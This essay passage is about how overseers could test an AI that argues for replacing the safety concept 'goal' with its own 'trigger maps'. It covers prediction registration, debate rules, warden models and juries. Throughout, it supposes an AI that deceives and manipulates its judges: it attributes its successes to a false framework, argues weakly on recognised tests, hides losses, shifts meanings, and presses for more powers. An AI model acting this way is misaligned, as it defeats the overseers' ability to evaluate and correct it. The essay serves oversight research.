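An advocate can fit an explanation to any result it already knows. Imre Lakatos, who had accused Kuhn of reducing revolutions to mob psychology, based his own standard on this problem. He judged research programmes, which are series of theories with an unchanging core and a "protective belt" of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and adjust the belt. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact.

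Astronomers twice adjusted Newton's theory in the same way, with opposite results. Uranus was deviating from its predicted orbit, so Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury was also deviating from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed unseen matter near the sun as the cause. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet they called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Nobody could properly explain Mercury's motion until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915.

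To apply Lakatos's standard, an overseer would ask the AI to write down its predictions in shared words, state what would count as failure, and store the document where the AI can't change it. This would expose a framework that fits past observations but fails to predict new ones.

A more capable AI could predict correctly from some other understanding of the domain, then credit its success to a false framework that it wants the overseer to adopt. Lakatos had no reason to consider this kind of cheating. The correct predictions would be evidence that the AI understands the domain, but not that the framework is true. The remedy is to have someone else derive the predictions from the written framework, as Poisson derived the bright spot from Fresnel's mathematics.

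False frameworks can also make successful predictions without cheating. In the early 1780s Priestley came to think inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, roasted lead should absorb it and turn back into metal. He heated roasted lead in the gas with a burning lens, and the gas disappeared as the metal formed. The hydrogen had actually combined with oxygen from the roasted lead to make water. He missed this because he did the experiment over water.

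A true framework can produce a false prediction because one of the assumptions around it is wrong. Patton notes that, for Kuhn, a false prediction counts against a particular theory but does not by itself challenge the framework. So the overseer should allow the AI to repair its framework if each repair comes with a new prediction. Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may degenerate before its supporters should abandon it, and Feyerabend objected that no one can use a standard without a time limit to decide when to stop. An overseer could set a limit beforehand, but might then give up on a framework that needed one more repair.

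### Teaching the concept and testing the learner

If a concept corresponds to something real, people who learn it should do better on problems they haven't seen. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person.

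AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network that evaluates positions and a search that explores how the game might continue. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with continuations that it rated lower, and looked for a direction v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t,

where z⁺(t) is the network's activity t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in a worse one. This means that the concept is at least as strongly present throughout the better plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to involve few of the network's units.

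Most of the resulting concepts were familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. They looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tried to teach each concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. The student trained on some examples and was then tested on new ones. It learned much faster from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Of the rest, the researchers kept those they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

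Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then studied three or four concepts each. For each concept, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concept. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
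| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 25 per cent of the puzzles correctly to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so it was worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what the examples of this concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples something that nobody could put into words, much as Kuhn thought science students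 do.

The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report that the average gain was statistically significant, but if we count only whether each score rose or fell, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about one time in nine. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would help rule this out, but the researchers describe such a comparison only for the AI student.

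The study counted a grandmaster's move as correct if AlphaZero would have played it, so the grandmasters were learning to agree with their teacher. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good. In other fields, a manipulator could exploit this scoring, because people could learn to predict their teacher's answers perfectly and learn nothing about the world, as a good student of phlogiston chemistry might have done. An overseer should therefore score learners against what actually happens, on problems the AI did not choose.

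A true concept can fail because it is hard to learn. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that one grandmaster failed to learn a concept, and that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. The concepts a capable AI relies on most may also be the furthest from human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

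### Restating the old view

An advocate who wants to replace a concept should be able to explain it in a way that its defenders accept. This test catches an AI that has misunderstood the old framework or is attacking a caricature of it. Patton discusses Kuhn's example of people who laughed at Einstein because they thought space couldn't be curved. By "space" they meant something that matter could not bend, and Newton's physics depended on space being like that, so it would be unfair to say they had merely assumed space was flat and never checked. An advocate must understand this to explain why anyone should now use the word differently.

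Defenders may approve a summary because it flatters them, so a better version of the test uses new cases. Kuhn expected good translators to learn to predict what the other side would say. The AI could predict how defenders of the old framework will describe fifty situations they haven't seen, and the overseer could compare its predictions with their answers.

A manipulator may find this the easiest of the six tests to pass, because understanding exactly how people think makes it easier to mislead them. Passing therefore shows that the AI is competent but gives little evidence about whether it is honest. Failing is more informative, because an AI that can't predict what people mean by a concept has no good basis for telling them that the concept is confused.

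But the defenders may also disagree among themselves. Lavoisier could have failed this test, because no single statement of the phlogiston theory would have satisfied all the chemists who held some version of it. To allow for this, the overseer can measure how accurately the defenders predict one another's answers and ask the AI only to match that accuracy.

### Listing what the new view gives up

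A new framework usually loses some of what the old one explained, and its advocate has little reason to mention the loss. René Descartes thought that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets round the sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction. Newton's theory of gravity replaced this account but did not explain the shared direction, since gravity would allow a planet to orbit the other way. An honest list of the theory's losses drawn up in 1700 would have included this one. Astronomers later explained the shared direction by supposing that the sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud.

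The overseer would ask the AI to list every question, explanation and check that people would have to give up to adopt the framework, and what would replace each one. The list can reveal that a framework seems simpler only because it leaves out something the old one tried to explain. She can also use it to decide which losses she can tolerate. For example, astronomers could wait for an explanation of why the planets all orbit in the same direction, but a hospital would need a replacement before it gave up its test for whether blood is safe to transfuse.

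A manipulative AI could hide one serious loss in a list of a hundred trivial ones, or describe it as progress. For example, "People will stop asking a meaningless question" may describe a loss fairly or disguise it. The defenders of the old view should therefore list the losses themselves, in their own vocabulary, before they see the AI's list.

A true framework can look bad on this test because its losses are easy to see before its gains appear. Patton interprets Kuhn as holding that general relativity accounted for different facts than Newton's physics did, and in a different way, rather than just for more facts. Anyone weighing the losses against the gains has to decide how much each is worth, and that may be what the two sides disagree about. Nobody can list every loss in advance, because some become clear only after years of work in the new framework.

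### Trials with false frameworks

The other tests examine the framework, but an overseer also needs to know how easily an advocate can convince her. She could find out by having an AI argue for frameworks that other people know to be false. The test should match the real case in the time allowed, the kind of advocate and the advocate's freedom to choose examples. The share of these false frameworks she accepts is her false acceptance rate.

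Suppose that one in ten of the frameworks an AI might propose is true, and that the overseer accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Out of 1,000 frameworks, she would accept 90 of the 100 true ones and 540 of the 900 false ones. Only 90 of the 630 that convinced her would be true, or 14 per cent. In general, the probability that a framework is true once it has convinced her is

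pa / (pa + (1 − p)f),

where p is the probability before she heard the argument, a is the share of true frameworks she accepts and f is her false acceptance rate.

This overseer's conviction is very weak evidence that the framework is true, because she would probably have been convinced even if it were false. Remaining unconvinced would have been stronger evidence against it, lowering the probability that it is true from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. If she accepted only 5 per cent of the 900 false frameworks, or 45, then 90 of the 135 that convinced her would be true. Being convinced would then raise the probability from 10 per cent to 67 per cent.

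A successful prediction can make up for a weak judge. Suppose the framework's prediction is 20 times likelier to come true if the framework is true than if it is false, for example 80 per cent against 4. A success would then raise a probability of 14 per cent, or odds of one to six, to 77 per cent, or odds of 20 to six. The overseer who started from 67 per cent would reach about 98 per cent. But the ratio of 20 has to hold among frameworks that have already convinced her. If the AI builds its arguments and predictions on the same private knowledge, a false framework that convinces her may also predict well, and a successful prediction should then count for much less.

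Measuring a low false acceptance rate takes many trials. If an overseer rejects all of ten false frameworks, her true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. She would have to reject 59 out of 59 to be 95 per cent confident that it is below 5 per cent. Nobody can go through 59 attempts at persuasion that each last months, so the trials would have to use many judges, and an average over many people may not describe the overseer who has to decide.

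An AI that recognised the trials as tests could argue weakly for the frameworks known to be false, which would make the overseer look harder to fool than she is. Those frameworks might also be easier to see through than one that a capable AI had designed to deceive her.

A judge can lower her false acceptance rate simply by becoming stubborn, but she will then reject more true frameworks too. If she accepts 5 per cent of false frameworks and only 10 per cent of true ones, her acceptance raises the probability that a framework is true from 10 per cent to just 18. The trials therefore have to include true frameworks that are new to her.

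### Updating on an idea the judge did not have

These calculations start from a probability that the overseer supposedly held before she heard the argument. But she had no opinion about the framework if it uses a concept she lacked. Chemists in 1760, for example, had never thought of the oxygen theory, so they hadn't judged it improbable. In standard Bayesian updating, people divide their confidence among a fixed list of hypotheses and shift it as evidence comes in. A hypothesis that isn't on the list has, in effect, a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

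*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem with a food inspector who expects salmonella in 1 per cent of dishes from a careful kitchen and 20 per cent from a careless one. She uses test strips on five dishes, and all five are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one, so standard updating makes her almost certain that the kitchen is careless. It then occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, which would make them all positive whatever was in the food.

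Their solution is to include a "catch-all" from the start, the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has listed yet. Its probability is above zero but has no definite value. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all and gives it the prior it would have had if she had thought of it earlier. She keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses the same. If all three have equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. These comparisons assume that one of the three is true, so she can't use them to work out how likely it is that all three are wrong.

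In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule, which they called "reverse Bayesianism", from a theory of how people choose. When people become aware of new possibilities, they move some probability to them but keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones. Someone who thinks rain is twice as likely as snow, and then hears of hail for the first time, should still think rain is twice as likely as snow.

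Neither rule determines how much probability to give the new idea at the start, and the result depends heavily on that choice. With a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent, being convinced raises a starting probability of 10 per cent to 67 per cent, but raises one of 1 per cent to only 15 per cent. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people could use base rates to set the starting probability. An overseer could, for instance, use the share of the AI's earlier frameworks that have held up, once there are enough of them to give a meaningful rate.

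Letting old evidence count in favour of new hypotheses is also risky. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times. The hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence gives the result a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it 1 in 1,024. If both had the same prior, updating would almost eliminate the true hypothesis. If the made-up hypothesis also specifies later tosses, each one has an even chance of refuting it, but someone can then propose another that fits every toss so far. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) proved that, because of such streams of hypotheses, Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses standard updating's guarantee that confidence will converge on the truth if the true hypothesis is on the list. An AI that can invent a new framework every hour could keep such a stream going indefinitely.

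Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by treating each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the person's own earlier beliefs did. Only new evidence can then raise its probability. This is a mathematical argument for registering predictions, though the rule is sometimes too strict. The inspector's five existing results gave her good reason to suspect her strips, but under this rule she would still need a new test, such as dipping a new strip in clean water, which would take very little effort.

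Both rules also assume that the old hypotheses still make sense once the new one arrives. The inspector can keep hers, but she has to redescribe her five infected dishes as five positive strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that evidence may change in this way, and that they have dealt with only one kind of theory change. A new framework may leave no neutral description of the evidence, or may imply that the old hypotheses were answers to a confused question, and then there is no sensible ratio to preserve. The overseer's 14 or 77 per cent is best taken as a rough guide to how much the evidence should move her, not as a measurement.

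### The tests applied to the goal score

The safety team has to decide whether to replace its goal score with the assistant's trigger maps. It could start by drawing 200 past tasks at random and listing the commands the system ran in each, without saying what the system was trying to do. Both sides could accept that description, and the team could then check which commands only the trigger maps explain and which only the goal score explains.

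To test the framework's predictions on new cases, the assistant would write down its trigger maps. People who had never spoken to it would use the maps to forecast what several systems will do in a hundred new tasks, while others would make forecasts from the goal score. If the forecasts were good only when the assistant made them, the team would have learned that the assistant knows a great deal about AI systems, but not that its framework is true. Some of the team could also learn to make trigger maps themselves and try them on systems the assistant had never examined.

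The assistant could show that it understands the concept it wants to drop by predicting which of fifty new cases each team member would call goal-directed. It would pass if it predicted their answers as well as they predict one another's. If the members predicted one another's answers poorly, that would support the assistant's claim that the concept is confused.

The list of losses matters most here, because the goal score is the team's check for systems that behave well only until the stakes are high. If the assistant dismisses this worry as part of the old confusion, the team can restate it without mentioning goals, by asking whether a system could behave well in a thousand ordinary tasks and then copy itself to an outside computer the first time it had the chance. The assistant has to explain how its maps would reveal such a system. If they can't, the team would be giving up a check without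 replacing it.

The team's false acceptance rate is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which theories of goals are false. But researchers could train some small models to keep a particular file in existence by any means available, and others to perform a few unrelated habits that happen to protect the file. Both sides could agree on what the training had rewarded, and tests in unfamiliar situations could confirm that only the first group finds new ways to protect the file. An AI would then argue, for each kind of model, that a list of triggers is all there is to know about its behavior. If judges believed this about as often for the first group as for the second, the team should give little weight to having been convinced. If judges rarely believed it for the first group, that would be only mildly reassuring, since large models may work differently from small ones.

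Even if the evidence made the team 77 per cent confident that the assistant was right, the team could start using the trigger maps and keep the goal score. There would still be almost one chance in four that the assistant was wrong and the score was measuring something real. Keeping the score would take some testing time and might delay a few safe systems, but dropping it could lead the team to release a dangerous one.

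## What rules would a debate about a new framework need?

Tests can supply evidence about a framework, but someone still has to hear both sides and decide whether to accept it, and the rules of the debate will affect the false acceptance rate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, shows what such rules have to achieve. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI company that uses a debate-trained AI for its own research. One copy of the AI works in an isolated data centre and sends back papers, while another advises the company's staff.

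### What good human input would require

The safety case treats debate as a less laborious substitute for having judges rule on every possible argument and counterargument. Training by debate can therefore make a system honest only if those rulings would mostly lead to the truth. That depends on what UK AISI calls "good human input", meaning judgments that reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions judges will face. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, so the developer mainly has to show that systematic mistakes stay within some limit.

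The researchers suggest comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. In other fields, they would check that the verdicts look reasonable and don't show familiar biases. Neither check would catch a mistaken concept. A chemist who ruled in 1770 that mercury was a compound would have agreed with the accepted answer and seemed reasonable to his colleagues. When concepts are in dispute, judges give good input only if they can recognise that their own concept is wrong, but won't give up a sound one because a skilled debater attacks it. Nobody has measured how often people manage both.

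The researchers expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One of their ideas is to let debaters block the kinds of claim people are likely to misjudge. In the goal example, the assistant would want to block every question about goals, which would leave its opponent with almost nothing to say. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* limits how many of the judge's answers a debater may override, but someone has to choose the limit. One suggestion in the online discussion was to raise the limit until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. That would show how many overrides debate can tolerate, but not how often the judges are wrong.

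### Before anyone argues

An advocate should have to declare at the start that it wants to replace a concept. Otherwise people may adopt a new framework without deciding to, through debates about other things. This might happen to the safety team after two hundred correct verdicts that all explained systems by their triggers. A declaration also gives the judge more verdicts to choose from. If she can only answer yes or no to "Does this system have a goal?", she can't rule that the question is confused. She could answer "not yet" when asked whether to replace the concept.

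Words change their meanings slightly all the time, so the rule should cover only concepts that important decisions depend on. The safety team might list "goal", "safe" and "permission". If one of these words seemed to change meaning during an ordinary debate, the judge or the other debater could stop the debate and ask for a declaration. An advocate that had relied on an undeclared change would lose. No one has tested this rule in an experiment.

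The old framework also needs a defender as capable as the advocate. If the advocate is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to find arguments that the defender can't answer. The experiments with AI judges also suggest that the defender's ability matters, since a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

If the assistant debated a copy of itself, the two sides would be equally capable, but both might find the new framework more natural. Models persuade better when they argue for what they believe, so the copy would probably defend the old concept, "goal", weakly. A model from another developer might believe in the old concept but might not know what the assistant knows. The team could hold one debate against each opponent and have people who use the old concept help to prepare its defence. If the new framework won only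 against the copy, the team should suspect that the copy's defence was weak.

The order of speaking matters too. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage because it could answer its opponent's latest argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters wrote each turn simultaneously, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders. A debate about a framework could easily use both measures.

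### During the argument

The safety case describes how a debater could make an invalid argument look valid by giving one word different meanings in different places. Suppose Alice argues that only systems with goals are dangerous, and that this system has no goal. In her first claim, "goal" means any outcome that a system reliably brings about. In her second, it means a description of an outcome stored in one part of the system. Both claims might be true, but together they don't show that the system is safe. A judge who sees only one of them won't notice the problem.

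Some debate protocols use cross-examination to deal with this. Bob can question saved copies of Alice separately, and no copy knows what the others have said. If one copy defines "goal" differently from another, Bob can show the judge both answers. The safety case relies on the prover-estimator protocol, which doesn't include cross-examination, and UK AISI lists combining the two as an open problem.

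Cross-examination won't expose a new meaning that Alice uses consistently. Each side should therefore list the words whose meanings it has changed, with the old meaning, the new one and a case where the two meanings lead to different answers. Each side should also restate its main claims in the other's vocabulary and mark whatever it can't restate. Carro's team used a related rule in 2026, requiring each debater to keep to one general position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up agreeing. But the team didn't compare debates with and without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

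Length limits have better support. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of their critic's speeches because the critic was winning almost regardless of who was right. When they used a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself, the critic also invented quotations, falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals. A debate about a framework should therefore use plain text, and a program should check every quotation against its source.

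Letting each side reply once also seems sensible. With the weakened judge, a reply from the model that had solved the problem raised accuracy almost to the level the ordinary judge reached without a reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but someone judging an unfamiliar framework may be more like a judge who can't solve the problem alone.

Short speeches are a poor way to teach a new concept, so judges could first spend several weeks learning both frameworks from randomly chosen examples, with no limit on explanation. The debate would then have short turns and a fixed limit on new technical terms. Researchers have measured the effect of debaters adding jargon, but they haven't tested a limit on it.

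Debaters should also have as little information as possible about individual judges. Models tend to choose the side they predict a judge will favor, and a defender that did this might give up a sound concept. There is less evidence that information about a listener makes an AI more persuasive. In the *LLM Wardens* experiment (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), an AI with a hidden aim sometimes received a profile of the person's personality and knowledge. The profile's estimated effect ranged from −19 to +20 percentage points depending on the kind of decision, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Earlier studies have had conflicting results. This rule is mainly a precaution against an AI that has worked with someone for years, which no experiment has examined. It is also easy to follow, because the team can choose judges who don't work with the assistant.

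### A third party that warns the judge

Wachowiak and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a second AI, which they called a warden, could protect people from the first. The warden reads the conversation, and after each message from the first AI it can privately advise the person or stay silent. It can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning.

Each of the study's 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant use, which strategy to present to a company's board, and where to invest. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. It succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time when people had no warden and 30.4 per cent when they had one. The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions. In the hiring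 decision, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden aim, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the appropriate choice. In the hiring decision, the warden sometimes flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment decision, it flagged honest advice to seek the highest expected return as possibly manipulative.

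Simulations with AI models in place of people suggest that a warden can be less capable than the AI it watches. Across 14 kinds of decision, the AI with a hidden aim succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a warden. This fell to 10.8 per cent with a warden as capable as that AI, and to 13.5 per cent with one only as capable as the model it was protecting. A team might well have an older, weaker model that it trusts more than the assistant and could use as the warden.

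False alarms would probably be more common in a debate about a framework than in the experiment. An honest advocate has to draw the judge's attention away from things she used to consider important, which could easily look like steering. The experiment's decisions also had better and worse answers that people could understand in their existing terms. It would be safer to have the warden report only what both sides can recognise, such as false deadlines, invented quotations and undeclared changes of meaning. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know whether their warden helped through its advice or by making people more careful, so a narrower warden might work less well.

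### Several judges who vote separately

Using several judges can make it harder for a debater to exploit any one judge's blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata made this theoretical case for juries in 2026. Suppose a debate could reach 10,000 claims and each judge would misjudge 100 of them. If three judges had unrelated blind spots, only about three claims would fool two or more of them. A dishonest debater might still find one of those three, but it would have far fewer chances.

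The protection disappears if the judges share their blind spots. If each of three judges independently has a probability p of being right, a majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges decide independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, because most people in the field have learned the same mistaken concept, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time. Adding more judges from that field would make the majority even less likely to be right.

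AI judges may share even more of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance in the share of judges who are wrong as

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K,

where K is the number of judges, ε is each one's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 are typical. By this formula, nine such judges would be only as steady as one to three independent ones. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single model.

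A jury that judges a new framework should include people who learned different concepts. Some could come from the field, some from neighbouring fields that don't use the disputed concept, and some could be newcomers. Newcomers are less attached to the old framework, but they may also be easier to convince of a false one, so they shouldn't form a majority.

The judges should vote privately and shouldn't have to agree. In the 2026 experiments by Carro's team, voting was the most accurate method for human judges, and discussion didn't measurably improve accuracy. The researchers also required unanimous verdicts from panels of three copies of one AI model. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent during discussion, and judges in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when they were free to disagree.

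### Voting again later

The judges should write down their reasons, wait several months without hearing from the advocate, and vote again. Political opinions that AI had changed mostly drifted back within ten months, so a second vote would probably remove some verdicts that depended on the temporary effect of the advocate's persuasion. But judges can forget good arguments too. The greater benefit of waiting is that new evidence can arrive, including the results of predictions the advocate registered before the debate.

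Later evidence should also be able to reopen an accepted verdict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to managing risks throughout a system's life, which is a purpose of safety cases in established safety-critical industries. A company that accepted a framework could similarly name the results that would make it reconsider, and check for them on fixed dates.

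Nobody has tested any of these rules in a dispute between frameworks. The table gives the closest evidence for each.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Declare that a concept is at stake | None |
| Provide an equally capable defender | Indirect: critics helped when they were better than the judge |
| Translate claims and list changed meanings | None; one study used a related rule without testing it |
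| Limit length | A limit stopped a critic from winning almost every time |
| Limit jargon | None for the limit itself |
| Hide the judges' identities | Mixed evidence that knowing about listeners helps an AI |
| Add a warden | Large benefit in everyday decisions, with some false alarms |
| Use several varied judges | Voting helped people; results for AI panels were mixed |
| Wait and vote again | Indirect: many changes of political opinion faded |

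### Accepting, pursuing and acting

A verdict for a new framework can be a decision to work on it without accepting it yet. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, or working on it to see what it can do. He thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems, but could reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved fewer so far. Kuhn thought the first supporters of a framework needed faith in it, but on Laudan's view they only need to think it promising enough to be worth their time.

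Most frameworks that judges find interesting but unproven could go into this second category. Pursuing them has risks too. An AI could make its framework appear to progress quickly by choosing easy problems, and people who work in a framework for a year may come to accept it without deciding to. Some of the team should therefore keep working with the old concepts while others explore the new ones.

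Acting on a framework is a further step, and how much evidence it requires depends on what could go wrong. Let P be the probability that the assistant is right about the goal score, D the expected harm from dropping the score if it is wrong, and c the cost of keeping the score. Dropping it makes sense only if

(1 − P)D < c,

or P > 1 − c/D. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, the team should be more than 99 per cent sure before it drops the score. It may need much less evidence to start using the trigger maps as an additional check.

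If the assistant is right, a low goal score may falsely reassure the team. The team can avoid this by still blocking a release when the score is high but no longer treating a low score as evidence of safety.

The safety case gives another reason to separate believing a framework from acting on it. The case applies only when the stakes are low enough that a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster. If a company acted immediately on a false framework, one wrong verdict could lead to hundreds of related mistakes. The safety case also lists the danger that the advising AI might persuade staff to give it more powers. If accepting a framework would remove a check on the AI or give it more access, people who took no part in the debate should decide separately whether to make that change.

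### The cost of being strict

These rules would keep out some true frameworks as well as false ones. As an illustration, suppose AIs propose 100 frameworks, 10 of them true. A lax procedure accepts 90 per cent of the true frameworks and 60 per cent of the false ones, while a strict procedure accepts 60 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Procedure | True accepted | False accepted | True rejected |
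| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax | 9 | 54 | 1 |
| Strict | 6 | 4 or 5 | 4 |

The strict procedure rejects three more true frameworks than the lax one and about 50 more false ones. The lax procedure would be better only if rejecting a true framework did more than 16 times as much harm as accepting a false one. If half of the proposed frameworks were true, the strict procedure would reject 15 more true ones and 27 or 28 more false ones. The lax procedure would then be better if rejecting a true framework did about twice as much harm as accepting a false one. A team should therefore reconsider how strict to be as it learns how often an AI's frameworks turn out to be true.

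A warden might improve the lax procedure without making it as strict. If the warden lowered the acceptance rates for true and false frameworks by as many percentage points as it changed people's choices in the experiment, the lax procedure would accept about 8 true frameworks and 22 or 23 false ones. That would be a large improvement, but most accepted frameworks would still be false.

People can keep pursuing the four true frameworks that the strict procedure rejects, and can ask for another hearing. But second hearings also give false frameworks another chance. If every rejected framework had a second hearing, and the judges' errors were independent of their earlier ones, the strict procedure would accept about 8 true and 9 false frameworks in total. With unlimited hearings, nearly every false framework would be accepted. An advocate should therefore have to bring new evidence, rather than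 a better speech, to get another hearing.

### The goal debate under these rules

Suppose the safety team adopts these rules before its assistant argues that "goal" is a confused concept. The word is on the team's list, so the assistant has to declare what it wants to change. The debate is then about whether the team should replace goals with learned triggers when it decides which systems to release. The assistant debates a copy of itself before one jury and debates another developer's model before a second jury. Two of the researchers who designed the goal test help prepare the defence.

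The assistant's list of changed meanings includes "safe". The team used to call a system safe if it had a low goal score, but the assistant would call it safe if none of its known triggers led to a harmful action. The assistant has to give a case in which the definitions differ, and the defender suggests a system with a dangerous trigger that nobody has found. That system might get a high goal score on the old test, but it would count as safe under the new definition. The case lets the judges see what they might lose by changing the definition before they decide whether goals exist.

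Each jury has nine members. Three belong to the safety team, three are AI researchers who have never used the goal score, and three test safety-critical software in other industries. None of them works with the assistant. They spend three weeks learning to use the goal score and the trigger maps, then read the debate in short turns. An older model acts as the warden. It warns the jurors when the assistant says that "everyone serious" has stopped talking about goals, but it doesn't object when the assistant draws their attention to triggers.

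Suppose the first jury votes six to three for the new framework and the second votes five to four for "not yet". The framework did better when its advocate debated a copy of itself, so the team has reason to doubt the first verdict. The team decides to pursue the framework without accepting it. Half the team works with trigger maps for six months, while the other half continues to study goals and looks for systems that the maps describe badly.

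By the second vote, the maps have predicted ordinary behaviour much better than the goal score has, and both juries favour the new framework. The team starts using the maps to decide which systems need further tests. It stops treating a low goal score as evidence of safety, but a high score can still block a release. The assistant objects that this makes no sense if goals don't exist. The team replies that it hasn't yet used the maps to detect a system that researchers trained to misbehave only when the stakes were high, and that a high score can block releases until it does.
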